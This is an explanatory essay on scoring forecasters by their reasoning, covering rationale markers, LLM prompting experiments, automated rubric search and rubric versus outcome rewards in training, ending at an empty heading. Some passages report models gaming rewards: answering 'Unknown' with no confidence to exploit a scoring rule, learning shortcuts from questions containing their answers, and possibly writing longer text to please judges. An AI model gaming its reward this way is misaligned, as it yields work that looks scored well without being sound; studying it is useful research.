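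Karvetski and colleagues therefore applied the weights from the old tournament, without refitting them, to 42,809 rationales from a newer study whose 24 questions all resolved in summer 2025. The forecasters were different people, and they gave ranges for quantities instead of probabilities of events. The correlations were 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, slightly lower than before. GPT-4o cannot have memorized these outcomes, so this is the strongest evidence that the markers measure something about the reasoning.

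Human readers did better in the new data. Their ratings of how helpful a rationale was had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, slightly higher than the markers' correlation. The ratings were still worse than the markers at identifying good forecasters (0.33), and readers still favoured long rationales. The markers' large advantage on single forecasts in the first comparison may therefore have been partly due to the checklist, the readers or the missing probabilities.

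### Markers and causes

None of these correlations shows that a habit makes anyone more accurate. Suppose that 100 forecasters know a lot about politics and have an average Brier score of 0.15, while another 100 know little and average 0.25. Among the knowledgeable forecasters, 80 regularly mention base rates. Among the others, 20 do. Mentioning base rates has no effect on accuracy in either group. Yet the 100 people who mention them average 0.17, and the 100 who do not average 0.23:

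mention base rates: (80 × 0.15 + 20 × 0.25) ÷ 100 = 0.17
do not mention them: (20 × 0.15 + 80 × 0.25) ÷ 100 = 0.23

A manager choosing between unfamiliar forecasters could still treat mentioning base rates as a sign of skill. But if a trainer persuaded every forecaster to mention them, no forecast would improve, and the manager could no longer use those mentions to tell who was skilled.

In real forecasting, accuracy and writing could have many common causes. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), another study of the Good Judgment Project, found that ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness all correlated with accuracy, and each could also affect how people write. For example, an able forecaster may notice that the deadline is close and mention it, but telling a less able forecaster to mention deadlines will not make them more able.

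### Training people

Randomly assigning forecasters to training can show whether the training improves accuracy or is merely associated with it, because the two groups should otherwise be similar. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues reported in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that training in probability and working in teams each improved accuracy during the first two years. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that the CHAMPS KNOW training, which took less than an hour, improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with a control group over all four years.

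This is the best evidence that some of the habits in these rubrics help the people who adopt them. But the trials tested the training as a whole, not each habit separately. Forecasters who reported using comparison classes more often did better, but they chose to do so themselves, so a common cause may explain both the habit and the accuracy. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* also challenges the original conclusions about teams and training. It estimates ability with an item-response model, related to the one described above for rubrics, and argues that uncontrolled differences in method affected the earlier results.

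If the training works by changing how people reason, their rationales should change too. Karvetski and colleagues tested this among forecasters in their first season of the tournament, comparing 214 randomly assigned to probability training with 199 who received none. The trained group's rationales scored higher on five markers after an adjustment for length: statistical reasoning, combining statistics with causes, recommended forecasting practices, use of accessible news or data, and reliance on facts. These markers closely match what the course taught. Yet the two groups were almost equally accurate, with standardized scores of −0.12 and −0.13.

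The comparison shows that marker scores can rise without a detectable improvement in accuracy. The sample is too small to show that the training taught people to write like good forecasters without making them any better. With about 200 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, so the comparison could easily miss a modest benefit.

An experiment in the final year came even closer to using a rubric as an incentive. The Good Judgment Project told some forecasters that it would judge them on how well their rationales followed CHAMPS KNOW, not on their accuracy. In the data from Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, trained people working alone under this rule wrote an average of 62 words per rationale, compared with 46 for those not under it. Their standardized accuracy was 0.00, compared with 0.01 for the others. Using a regression across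 all years and conditions, the researchers estimate that being judged on process added about 21 words but only 0.04 to standardized accuracy, less than half the estimated benefit of training. These figures leave out people who wrote few rationales, so the groups may not be fully comparable, but the rule clearly affected the writing more than the forecasts.

### Putting the advice in a prompt

Language models make it easier to test one habit at a time, because the same model can answer the same question with and without a piece of advice. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four models 100 questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. A control prompt asked only for a probability, and 37 other prompts each added an instruction, such as starting from the historical frequency of similar events,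 listing pros and cons, or imagining how the forecast might fail.

Most of the instructions made little difference. Starting from a base rate improved the Brier score by 0.011 in the main analysis, which could have been chance. In a simpler analysis, the gain was 0.016 and statistically significant, but that analysis treated four models' answers to the same question as independent, which overstates the evidence.

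Two prompts clearly made the forecasts worse. Telling the model to reason in a Bayesian way, starting with a prior probability and updating it on specific information, worsened the score by 0.030. Asking it for several answers and then a choice between them worsened the score by 0.033. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models may have imitated Bayesian updating without actually doing it. If so, their rationales could have fully met a criterion that requires only that the forecaster revise an initial estimate. The Bayesian prompt also produced the most extreme forecasts, on average 20 points from 50%, compared with 13 for the control. This extremeness is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the worse score, since asking for step-by-step reasoning produced forecasts 17 points from 50% without making them worse.

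In a second experiment, the researchers combined the more promising instructions and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. No combination clearly helped. A prompt written by superforecasters made the forecasts worse by 0.023 in the main analysis. It instructed the model to state its odds, think of two or three related events, work out how each would change those odds, and then give a final answer. A procedure that a good forecaster finds useful may not help a person or model that lacks the judgment to carry it out.

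These results do not rule out a benefit from base rates. The models' typical Brier score was about 0.22, so gains of 0.011 and 0.016 are roughly 5% and 7%, close to the 6% to 11% gains from training people. One hundred questions may be too few to confirm an effect of this size. The models also received no news or other evidence about the questions, so they had little to combine with a base rate. All the models date from 2024. Later models that reason at length before answering may already use base rates without a reminder, or may be better at following the harder instructions.

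### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A forecaster can also be right without good reasoning. An AI system may remember the answer, which people testing it can easily miss. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) asked models about events that had already resolved, while pretending that the date was earlier. Without search tools, GPT-5.4 chose the right answer 69% of the time, but this fell to 53% after the researchers removed questions that had opened before its training data ended. A rationale for one of the removed questions could look excellent and still have played no part in producing the answer.

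The researchers built a reference for each of 345 questions after it resolved, so that they could examine more than the forecasters' answers. One AI agent collected articles and explained how the outcome came about, and another turned the explanation into a graph of dated events and their causes. The forecasting agents could only access articles from before their simulated date, and some also had to draw a causal graph. The researchers measured what share of the sources an agent used were in the reference, and how many of the five most important events appeared in the agent's graph. The table compares correct and incorrect forecasts.

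| Agent's tools | Measure | Correct forecasts | Incorrect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, no search | Key events found | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Search, no graph | Sources in the reference | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| Search and graph | Key events found | 10.8% | 8.0% |
| Search and graph | Sources in the reference | 62.6% | 48.0% |

For agents with only one of the tools, correct forecasts were hardly better grounded than incorrect ones. The difference was clearer for agents with both, particularly in their sources. But drawing a graph did not make agents more accurate. Agents that could search were right 68.8% of the time without a graph and 64.4% with one. Chi and colleagues think the hard part is the last step, turning a list of causes into a probability. This fits the tournament results, where the most heavily weighted marker was whether the probability matched the argument.

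Human reviewers accepted only 68% of the 492 reference events they checked and rejected 23% for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that did not support the event. An agent also gets no credit for a relevant article if the reference cites a different one. Most importantly, the reference measures agreement with an account written after the outcome was known. If a trade agreement succeeded because a bill reached parliament in May, an agent forecasting in March could get credit for that event only by predicting its date to within a week.

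## Finding criteria by search instead of asking

Karvetski and colleagues wrote their sixty markers first and then checked which ones correlated with accuracy. The same check can also guide the writing of a rubric. A language model proposes a rubric, a judge uses it to score a set of rationales, and the search keeps the rubric if its scores agree with how well the forecasters did. The model then revises the rubrics that were kept, and the cycle repeats. This method doesn't require interviewing analysts or fitting a regression to their judgments.

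Without the check, this would just be asking a model for criteria. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that generating a rubric directly from a query does not explicitly test whether a plausible rubric is useful.

### How Echo searches

The main example in forecasting is Echo, a system from the company UniPat AI. It includes a forecasting model called EchoZ and a public leaderboard that compares 12 models on more than 1,000 active questions. UniPat AI's press release launching EchoZ (2026) describes a procedure called Automated Rubric Search, and *Echo*, an article from the AI news outlet Machine Heart, adds some details of how it works. Language models propose rubrics that score reasoning from 1 to 5 on each dimension. The system ranks the forecasting models by their scores on each rubric, compares that ranking with their ranking on resolved questions, and revises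 the rubrics to bring the two rankings closer together. It does this separately for each domain, such as politics or sports. UniPat AI uses the resulting rubrics to train EchoZ before outcomes are known.

The ranking on resolved questions uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for the score that player A should expect against player B, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5:

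expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. In Echo, a match compares two models' forecasts on the same question at the same time. The timing matters because a question usually gets easier as its deadline approaches. Echo fits all the ratings at once to the whole record of matches instead of updating them after each match.

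To compare the two rankings, Echo uses Spearman's correlation. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then without ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Identical rankings give ρ = 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. Suppose the Elo order of five models is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a rubric ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four models are one place off, so ρ = 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8.

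UniPat AI reports that the best rubric for politics has 20 dimensions and names two of them. "Absence signal recognition" means treating the absence of an event as evidence. The "words vs. deeds distinction" separates statements on social media from what an executive has done.

These closely resemble the experienced analyst's habits of treating a missing bill as evidence and discounting official statements. A search might find the first habit where an interview would miss it, since Nisbett and Wilson expected people to underreport how much absences influence them. The marker closest to the second habit was too rare in the tournament data to test, so Echo's result, if sound, provides evidence that the tournament data could not.

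### How well a useless rubric can do

A search that tries many rubrics on a few models will find some that fit by luck. Suppose there are 12 models, as on Echo's leaderboard, and 1,000 candidate rubrics that have nothing to do with forecasting, so that each one puts the models in a random order. A single random order has a correlation above about 0.5 with the Elo ranking one time in 20. The best of 1,000 does much better. To have an even chance that at least one candidate exceeds some level, each candidate needs only a 0.07% chance of exceeding it:

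1 − (1 − 0.0007)^1000 ≈ 0.5

For 12 models, that level is about 0.83. So the best rubric found by searching among useless ones would typically agree with the Elo ranking slightly better than the rubric in the five-model example did. The next table gives the typical best correlation for searches of different sizes. Its last column uses the number of forecasters in Karvetski and colleagues' comparison of their markers with human readers.

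| Unrelated rubrics tried | 12 models | 30 models | 141 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.27 |

Testing more candidate criteria raises how high the best one can score by luck, and testing them on more forecasters lowers it. Results from testing a thousand candidates with only 12 models as forecasters are therefore unreliable.

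Real searches differ from this calculation in two opposing ways. Many candidates will be near copies of one another, so 1,000 of them count as fewer independent tries. But candidates are revised to match the Elo ranking, so they can get closer to it than the same number of blind guesses would.

The practical way to find the chance level is to simulate it. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents rank experiments by their expected results, draws 4,000 random submissions for each task and takes the score that only 5% of them exceed. For tasks with fewer than seven experiments, that threshold is between 0.71 and 0.80, even for a single guess. UniPat AI could shuffle the Elo ranking, rerun the entire search against it, and repeat this many times. If the rubrics found this way matched the shuffled rankings nearly as well as the original rubrics matched the real one,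 the original match could easily be due to chance.

The Elo ranking is also a shaky target. EchoZ led with 1034.2 points, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 1032.2. On the usual scale, a lead of two points means winning 50.3% of the time. When UniPat AI varied a core parameter of its scoring system, EchoZ stayed first, but GPT-5.2 moved between second and ninth. If the other models kept their order, that one move would leave a correlation of only 0.80 between the two versions of the leaderboard:

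1 − 6 × (7² + 7 × 1²) ÷ (12 × 143) = 0.80

A rubric that reproduced one version perfectly would therefore fit the other no better than a lucky useless rubric might.

As with Collopy and Armstrong's forecasting rules, the success of the whole would provide little evidence about any one part. With 20 dimensions and 12 models, many different sets of weights could reproduce the ranking exactly.

Neither the press release nor Machine Heart's article states how many models the search used, how many candidates it tried, or how high the winning correlation was. A second announcement from UniPat AI, published as sponsored content, describes the search in one sentence. The company also published stress tests of the leaderboard and reported that the rankings stayed stable when it dropped up to 70% of the data or removed up to six models. None of the three texts reports a test of the rubrics on models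 or questions that the search had not seen.

### What a held-out test would need

To run such a test, UniPat AI would freeze the rubric, apply it to new models answering new questions, and compare the scores with results once the questions resolve. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) builds a similar check into the search. Its system, which grades answers to medical questions, accepts a revised criterion only if it improves agreement with reference judgments on held-out cases and a review finds that its meaning has stayed the same. The check becomes less reliable with repeated use because revisions can start to fit the held-out cases too, so a final set of cases should stay untouched until the end.

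Twelve models are too few to split between searching for a rubric and testing it. Holding out four for the test leaves eight for the search, and four models have only 24 possible orders, so a useless rubric would get a perfect score one time in 24. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests forecasting in simulated worlds, shares a larger pool of 30 models with the main ForecastBench leaderboard. With 15 for the search and 15 for the test, a useless rubric chosen in advance would score above about 0.45 only one time in 20.

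A rubric could pass this test by detecting general capability from the quality of the prose, without measuring anything specific to forecasting. More capable models forecast better, and they also write clearer and more thorough rationales. Among 23 models on ForecastBench, forecasting performance had a correlation of 0.68 with an index of general capability. A rubric that detected only capability could approach that figure on old and new models alike. Ranking models against one another cannot rule this out. It would be more convincing if the rubric could distinguish better from worse rationales by the same model on the same questions.

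### Comparing attempts by one model

Two methods from outside forecasting look for criteria within a single model's work. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that search the web to answer factual questions requiring several pieces of information. The agent attempts each question eight times. The method selects the attempt whose answer best matches the correct one, the runner-up, and the worst attempt. Another language model compares the best attempt with each of the other two and writes criteria based on how the agent's searches differed. Comparing the best attempt with the worst exposes large mistakes, while comparing it with the runner-up can reveal smaller differences.

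Each draft criterion is then tested on the eight attempts it came from. Its scores must vary enough to separate the attempts, and their correlation with answer quality must be at least zero. This is a low bar, since a criterion unrelated to success would meet the second condition about half the time. Before any drafts are used, eight must accumulate, and a model then merges their recurring ideas into general criteria, of which the system keeps at most six. The system continues to measure each criterion's correlation with answer quality on later questions and drops the criterion if the running correlation falls below zero. It also drops a criterion that no longer separates attempts, for instance because the agent now always meets it. These later checks do more than the first test to remove criteria that passed by chance.

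Liu and colleagues trained agents of three sizes, measured in billions of parameters, using the criteria as part of the reward. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on four sets of test questions.

| What the reward included | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 55.6 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| Also criteria written from the question and its answer | 56.9 | 56.9 | 56.7 |
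| Also criteria from comparing attempts, used once | 58.6 | 58.5 | 60.1 |
| Also criteria from comparing attempts, kept and reused | 59.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the reward and accuracy rose. Criteria based on real attempts beat criteria that a model wrote without seeing any, although the judge also applied the two sets differently. Filtering and reuse added a further 1.0 to 2.7 points.

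The other method uses only successful attempts. In *AutoRubric*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues train a model on problems that combine text with images, such as geometry questions with a diagram. (The paper is unrelated to Rao and Callison-Burch's grading software of almost the same name.) The model attempts each problem eight times. If more than three attempts reach the correct answer, another language model lists the steps those attempts share, and that list becomes the problem's rubric. The method produced rubrics for 26,144 of the 38,870 problems (67%), with three or four criteria on average, but none for problems the model rarely solved.

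Across five benchmarks, training with these rubrics raised average accuracy from 53.8% to 55.3%, compared with rewarding correct answers alone. The share of answers that were both correct and consistent with the model's own reasoning rose more, from 47.1% to 53.2%. A judge without rubrics raised that share only to 49.4%, so the rubrics improved on the judge alone.

A step that recurs in successful attempts may be just as common in failures, and this method cannot detect that. Every accurate rationale about the trade agreement might mention the ministers' statements, but so might every inaccurate one. This does limited harm in geometry, where correct solutions often have to include the same steps, but good forecasts have no such steps in common.

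Comparing successful forecasts with failed ones can mislead, because the results depend partly on luck. Suppose a model makes eight forecasts about the trade agreement, ranging from 20% to 90%, and the government signs. The 90% forecast now has the best Brier score and the 20% forecast the worst. A model asked to explain the difference would probably write a criterion that favors trusting ministers. If the true chance of signing was 20%, this mistake would occur one time in five. Making 80 forecasts instead of eight would not help, because they would all be scored against the same outcome. Factual questions have less of this problem, because their answers are fixed and sound searching leads to a good score more dependably. A forecasting version of ARBOR would need to test each criterion on many separate questions before using it.

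### Success without an expert

UniPat AI credits its politics dimensions to "data-driven search, not human intuition". This fairly describes how the system selects criteria, since it could keep the dimension on absence signals even if nobody at the company believed in them.

Candidate criteria proposed by a language model can still draw on human ideas. A model that proposes separating words from deeds has learned from a great deal of human writing, some of it by analysts explaining their work. Human ideas can also enter through the instructions. Liu and colleagues give their criterion-writing model a description of an ideal search agent, which uses specific names in its queries and answers once it has enough evidence. They also tell the model to rely on the attempts in front of it and not on generic best practice. Even so, the two criteria that the system reused most, making precise queries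 about a named subject and stopping when the evidence is sufficient, had already appeared in that description, although the attempts may have supported them too.

A search can also find only the differences present in the rationales it examines. If all 12 models start from a base rate, a criterion about base rates cannot distinguish between them, however much their accuracy depends on it. Searching the rationales also will not reveal that a government's reassignment of its chief negotiator matters if none of them mentions it. An experienced analyst may both start from a base rate and notice the reassignment.

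The criteria a search finds depend on the ranking it is meant to match. *Co-ReAct* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for AI agents and also rewards it by Spearman's correlation, but with an expert consensus ranking of the agent's possible next actions. A similar search using a ranking by forecasting experts would favor criteria that reproduce their opinions, including the mistaken ones. Echo uses resolved forecasts, so it favors criteria that describe whatever features of the models' reasoning accompany success. Those could include habits that no analyst has, or habits that analysts have but would disown.

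The search that produced Echo's two politics dimensions did not use the experienced analyst's work, so their resemblance to her habits does not show that the search extracted her method. To find out whether she uses a criterion that a search produced, a researcher would have to apply judgment analysis to her own forecasts. If the criterion makes no difference to her forecasts, it is not part of her method, though it may still be a good criterion.

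## Process scores as training rewards

A rubric can be used to train a forecasting model as well as to grade its forecasts, and UniPat AI trains its model with the rubrics that Echo finds. The hope is that a model rewarded for reasoning well will also forecast well. If so, it could learn from a question years before anyone knows the answer.

### From score to reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models this way on questions in medicine and science. For each question, a language model wrote 7 to 20 yes-or-no criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version, these labels have weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, and the reward is a weighted sum like the one described earlier. In another, the judge reads the whole list and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

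The model answers each question several times (16 in these experiments), and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Suppose the model writes four rationales about the trade agreement, with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the first rationale with a strength of 0.3 and away from the last with the same strength. The usual version of this algorithm, called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), also divides these differences by their standard deviation.

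On 1,000 health conversations set aside for testing, a model trained with the single-score version earned 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for a model trained on a judge's overall impression without a rubric. This test resembled the training because it was also graded with rubrics, which physicians had written. On multiple-choice science questions, which were graded without rubrics, the relative gain was at most 7%.

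The rubric writer could also see a reference answer, which nobody has for a question about a trade agreement still under negotiation. Without the reference answer, the score fell to 32.0%. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than criteria written for each question.

### The SEIPH rubric

Chai and colleagues use one fixed rubric for every question, but they apply it to short stretches of work. Their agent, DeepForecaster, searches the web until it decides to update a written record of its beliefs. The record contains its current probabilities and the reasons for them, the evidence so far, a summary of past searches and a list of what to look for next. The software then deletes the raw search results, and the agent continues with only the question and the record. Each stretch between updates, called a segment, gets its own reward.

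The rubric is called SEIPH, after its five dimensions. Suppose that in one segment the agent finds no bill on parliament's list. It then opens four articles that all quote the same ministerial press release, counts them as separate support for the deal, and lowers its forecast from 50% to 35%. A judge might score the segment like this:

| Dimension | The three criteria | Scores | Total ÷ 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
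| Search | Seeks information that could change the forecast; covers the main unknowns with specific queries; stops or changes direction when results repeat | 2, 2, 1 | 0.83 |
| Evidence | Uses identifiable, authoritative sources; checks that evidence is current and on the right subject; does not count copies or rumors as independent support | 2, 2, 0 | 0.67 |
| Inference | Separates facts from assumptions; considers a competing scenario or contrary evidence; explains how present evidence could produce the outcome | 2, 2, 1 | 0.83 |
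| Probability | Ranks the outcomes as the evidence suggests; bases the number on a base rate, market price or scenarios; updates in proportion to new evidence | 2, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| History | Records findings faithfully; keeps conflicts and uncertainty; leaves a short, useful summary for the next segment | 2, 2, 2 | 1.00 |

The five results average 0.80. The reward is then:

reward = average score, if there is no critical violation
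reward = −1, if there is one

Critical violations include inventing a fact, distorting the record, drifting to a different event or date, using a leaked outcome and giving invalid probabilities. If the agent had written, without a source, that a committee rejected the budget, its reward would fall from 0.80 to −1. One point on one criterion is worth 1/30, so this drop would equal the loss of 54 points. Because the penalty is so large, false alarms would also lower rewards substantially. If a judge wrongly flagged one in ten segments like this one, their average reward would fall to 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.1 = 0.62.

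The judge is a language model, GLM-5.2, which sees the segment and the record the agent started with. It is instructed not to make its own forecast or reward length, the number of searches or use of the rubric's vocabulary. It must cite evidence from the segment for each score. It can give full marks to an agent that sensibly leaves its forecast unchanged. The training questions resolved only after training, so neither the agent nor the judge could look up the answers.

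### What the training achieved

Chai and colleagues first trained Qwen3.6, a 35-billion-parameter model, to imitate 4,730 well-formed segments. GLM-5.2 had screened these for invented facts and similar faults, but not for whether the forecasts came true. They then trained the model with rubric rewards on 680 questions. One version used GRPO, and the other used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of with the rewards of other attempts.

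The table shows Brier scores on ForecastBench and on Polymarket-Sim, the researchers' own set of questions from Polymarket. For two of the Polymarket-Sim results, the paper gives only the difference from the market's score of 0.134, so the table shows 0.134 plus that difference.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench (229 questions) | Polymarket-Sim (126 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary search agent | 0.198 | 0.221 |
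| Untrained, with belief record | not tested | 0.193 |
| Belief record and imitation | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Belief record, imitation and rubric (PPO) | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Belief record, imitation and rubric (GRPO) | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Ordinary search agent and rubric (PPO) | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| Ordinary search agent and rubric (GRPO) | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Market price | not tested | 0.134 |

The PPO version of DeepForecaster had the best Brier score of any AI system tested on both sets. GPT-5.5 scored 0.184 and 0.205, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.199 and 0.153. The market still did better than all of them.

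The rubric rewards contributed most of the score improvement on ForecastBench (0.041 of 0.047) but only about a fifth of it on Polymarket-Sim (0.015 of 0.074).

The smaller gain, on Polymarket-Sim, could easily be luck. Suppose the difference between two models' scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. Over 126 independent questions, the average difference would have a margin of error of about 0.026, which is larger than both that gain and DeepForecaster's 0.013 deficit to the market. Over 229 questions, the margin would be about 0.019, so the ForecastBench gain is harder to explain by chance, although the margin would be wider if the questions were related.

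The ordinary search agents are the cleanest test of the rubric because they differ from the untrained model only in their rubric training. The untrained model scored 0.221 on Polymarket-Sim. GRPO improved this to 0.162, but PPO worsened it to 0.238 and reduced the number of correct answers from 88 to 82. These agents received one reward for a whole run instead of one per segment, and Chai and colleagues conclude that segments make rubric training more effective. This is plausible, but the segment-trained models also had the belief record and the imitation stage, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of segments.

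The agents could also look up market prices, and the rubric accepts a price as a basis for a forecast. One agent gave a 4% chance that a character in a television episode would say "leprechaun". It then learned that a main character was half leprechaun, saw a high price on Polymarket, and explicitly used that price in raising its forecast to 95%. Some of DeepForecaster's accuracy may therefore come from the market that serves as its benchmark. The Polymarket-Sim questions were due to resolve the next day, so they cannot show whether the training helps with forecasts over several years, where a process reward would be most useful.

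After rubric training, the average run grew from 41,400 tokens (pieces of words) to 47,100 with PPO and 51,500 with GRPO, mostly because the agents reasoned at greater length. They also updated their records slightly more often, after fewer searches. The extra reasoning may be useful deliberation, or the judge, despite its instructions, may favor longer text, as the human readers of tournament rationales did. The GRPO version, which wrote the most, had worse Brier scores than the PPO version on both sets.

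The paper includes no version of the model trained on outcomes. So it can't show that a rubric reward works better than an outcome reward, even though the weakness of outcome rewards is its main argument for using a rubric.

### The argument for rewarding the process

The argument for process rewards has four premises:

- Outcomes arrive too late.
- A single outcome says little about the quality of a forecast.
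- A judge can recognize, without the outcome, the reasoning that leads to better forecasts.
- Training a model to raise the judge's score improves its forecasts.

Developers don't always have to wait for outcomes, because they can train a model on events that happened after its training data ended, whose results they already know. They have to keep later news out of the model's searches, which is difficult on the live web. A rubric lets the model practice on open questions with live search. Unlike outcome scoring, it also works for questions that won't resolve for ten years.

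The noise is real, and Chai and colleagues prove a theorem about it. Let the final reward be the Brier score with its sign flipped. At any moment, the agent has an expected final reward, given everything it has done so far. The ideal reward for a segment is the change in that expectation:

ideal reward = expected final reward after the segment − expected final reward before it

Suppose the agent could expect a final reward of −0.25 before a segment. During the segment it learns that there is no bill and settles on 20%, which is the true chance, so its expected reward rises to −0.16. The ideal reward for the segment is 0.09. An outcome reward, measured from the same starting point of −0.25, is 0.21 if the government does not sign and −0.39 if it does:

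0.8 × 0.21 + 0.2 × (−0.39) = 0.09

Both rewards average 0.09, but the outcome reward has a standard deviation of 0.24, while the ideal reward is the same every time. More generally, by the theorem, a rubric whose score always equals the ideal reward pushes the model in the same direction on average as the outcome would, with less noise.

However, this assumes that the judge can already measure how much each segment improves the expected Brier score, which is the third premise in its strongest form. SEIPH does not tie its points to Brier scores. A careful, well-documented segment that adds no new information has an ideal reward of about zero but could still score close to 1. The tournament markers correlated only weakly with the accuracy of single forecasts. Even allowing for luck, this is far from proof that a judge can measure a segment's value.

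Chai and colleagues also prove that an imperfect rubric keeps its advantage if its error is small enough, which means below 0.24 in the example, where only the outcome varies. But this result concerns a single segment, and training combines many. If the same kind of segment occurs on 64 independent questions, the noise in the average outcome reward falls to 0.24 ÷ √64 = 0.03. Averaging does not reduce a rubric error of 0.10 that is in the same direction each time, so the rubric's error would then be larger than the noise in the outcome reward.

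A model can learn the worse of two methods because of such a bias. Suppose that each event has a true chance of 20%. One method forecasts 20%, and a wordier one forecasts 30%. The first method's expected Brier score is better by 0.01. One rubric scores the better method higher by 0.03 on average, and another scores the wordier method higher by 0.03. For both rubrics, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. The table shows how often the better method would have the higher average reward.

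| Independent questions | Outcome reward | Rubric that favors the better method | Rubric that favors the worse method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 74% | 26% |
| 100 | 87% | 98% | 2% |
| 400 | 99% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

A good rubric lets the model learn from fewer questions, but if the rubric is biased, training on more questions only makes the model more certain to learn that bias. Outcome rewards have a weaker version of this problem when questions are related, since a single unexpected event may affect the answers to all fifty questions about one election.

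The fourth premise is causal, so the tournament correlations cannot establish it. Chai and colleagues' experiments support it only partly, because the same rubric improved one ordinary search agent and made another worse. Their check of 150 runs is also a problem for the premise, because if the reasoning errors they found had little effect on accuracy, training them away will not improve accuracy much.

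### Forecasters trained on outcomes

Models trained on outcomes have also improved a great deal. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 resolved questions. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is another proper score. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, and the typical gap between its probabilities and the actual frequencies fell by half. Turtel and colleagues object to model judges because a judge sees the same information as the forecaster and can pass on its own biases, whereas an outcome provides new information.

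Outcome rewards can fail too. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, an earlier paper by Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), reports that standard GRPO made a model overconfident. The model put 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, some of them at exactly zero. When the researchers removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the share fell to 8%, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or broke into gibberish. They then penalized gibberish and missing explanations, which added a small process reward to their outcome reward. Their best system averaged seven runs and scored 0.190 on 1,265 questions (lower is better), against 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.151 for market prices.

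Yes-or-no questions give a particularly noisy training signal because bad reasoning gets the right answer about half the time. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, 2025) therefore used language models to turn news articles into about 52,000 questions with open answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. Their model, OpenForecaster, gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. It scores 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one.

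When this score was the only reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. The arithmetic explains why. An honest guess with a 5% chance of being right earns, on average:

0.05 × 0.0975 − 0.95 × 0.0025 = 0.0025

That is barely more than the zero reward for answering "Unknown" at 0% confidence. Adding a full point for a correct answer raises the expected reward to 0.0525, and after this change the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time. A proper score rewards honest probabilities, but it may give a model little reason to look for an answer.

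More than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answers before the researchers fixed them. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the work, reports that training on unfiltered questions made models worse by teaching them shortcuts. After training on the cleaned questions, the 8-billion-parameter OpenForecaster had a better Brier score on 302 new questions than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

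These models received news with the question, but in *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used outcomes to train an agent that does its own searching, as DeepForecaster does. The agent forecast each of 1,028 events on several dates, using only news available by then, and the outcome determined the reward for every forecast. On 230 new events, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale that runs from 0 to 2 because the questions can have many possible answers. With only one forecast date per event, it reached 0.668.

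To see what had improved, Ye and colleagues gave the articles found by the trained and untrained agents to several models that could not search. Every model forecast slightly better from the trained agent's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. When both agents read the same articles, the trained one forecast better by about 0.06. Outcome rewards had improved both its searching and its judgment, even though nobody had specified what a good search looks like. But outcome rewards improve searching only if the model searches during training. When Ye and colleagues trained the same base model by OpenForecaster's method, which supplies the articles, it searched less than it had before training, and its score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765.

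They also show mathematically why GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cause overconfidence. The division weights outcomes differently, so the model no longer does best by reporting its honest probabilities. In their experiments, removing the division improved the probabilities, and the model's top choice was correct about as often as before.

These results can't be compared directly with DeepForecaster's because the models and questions differ. A fair test would train three copies of one model on the same questions, one with a rubric reward, one with an outcome reward and one with a mixture of the two, then compare their results on new questions.

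### People judged on process or results

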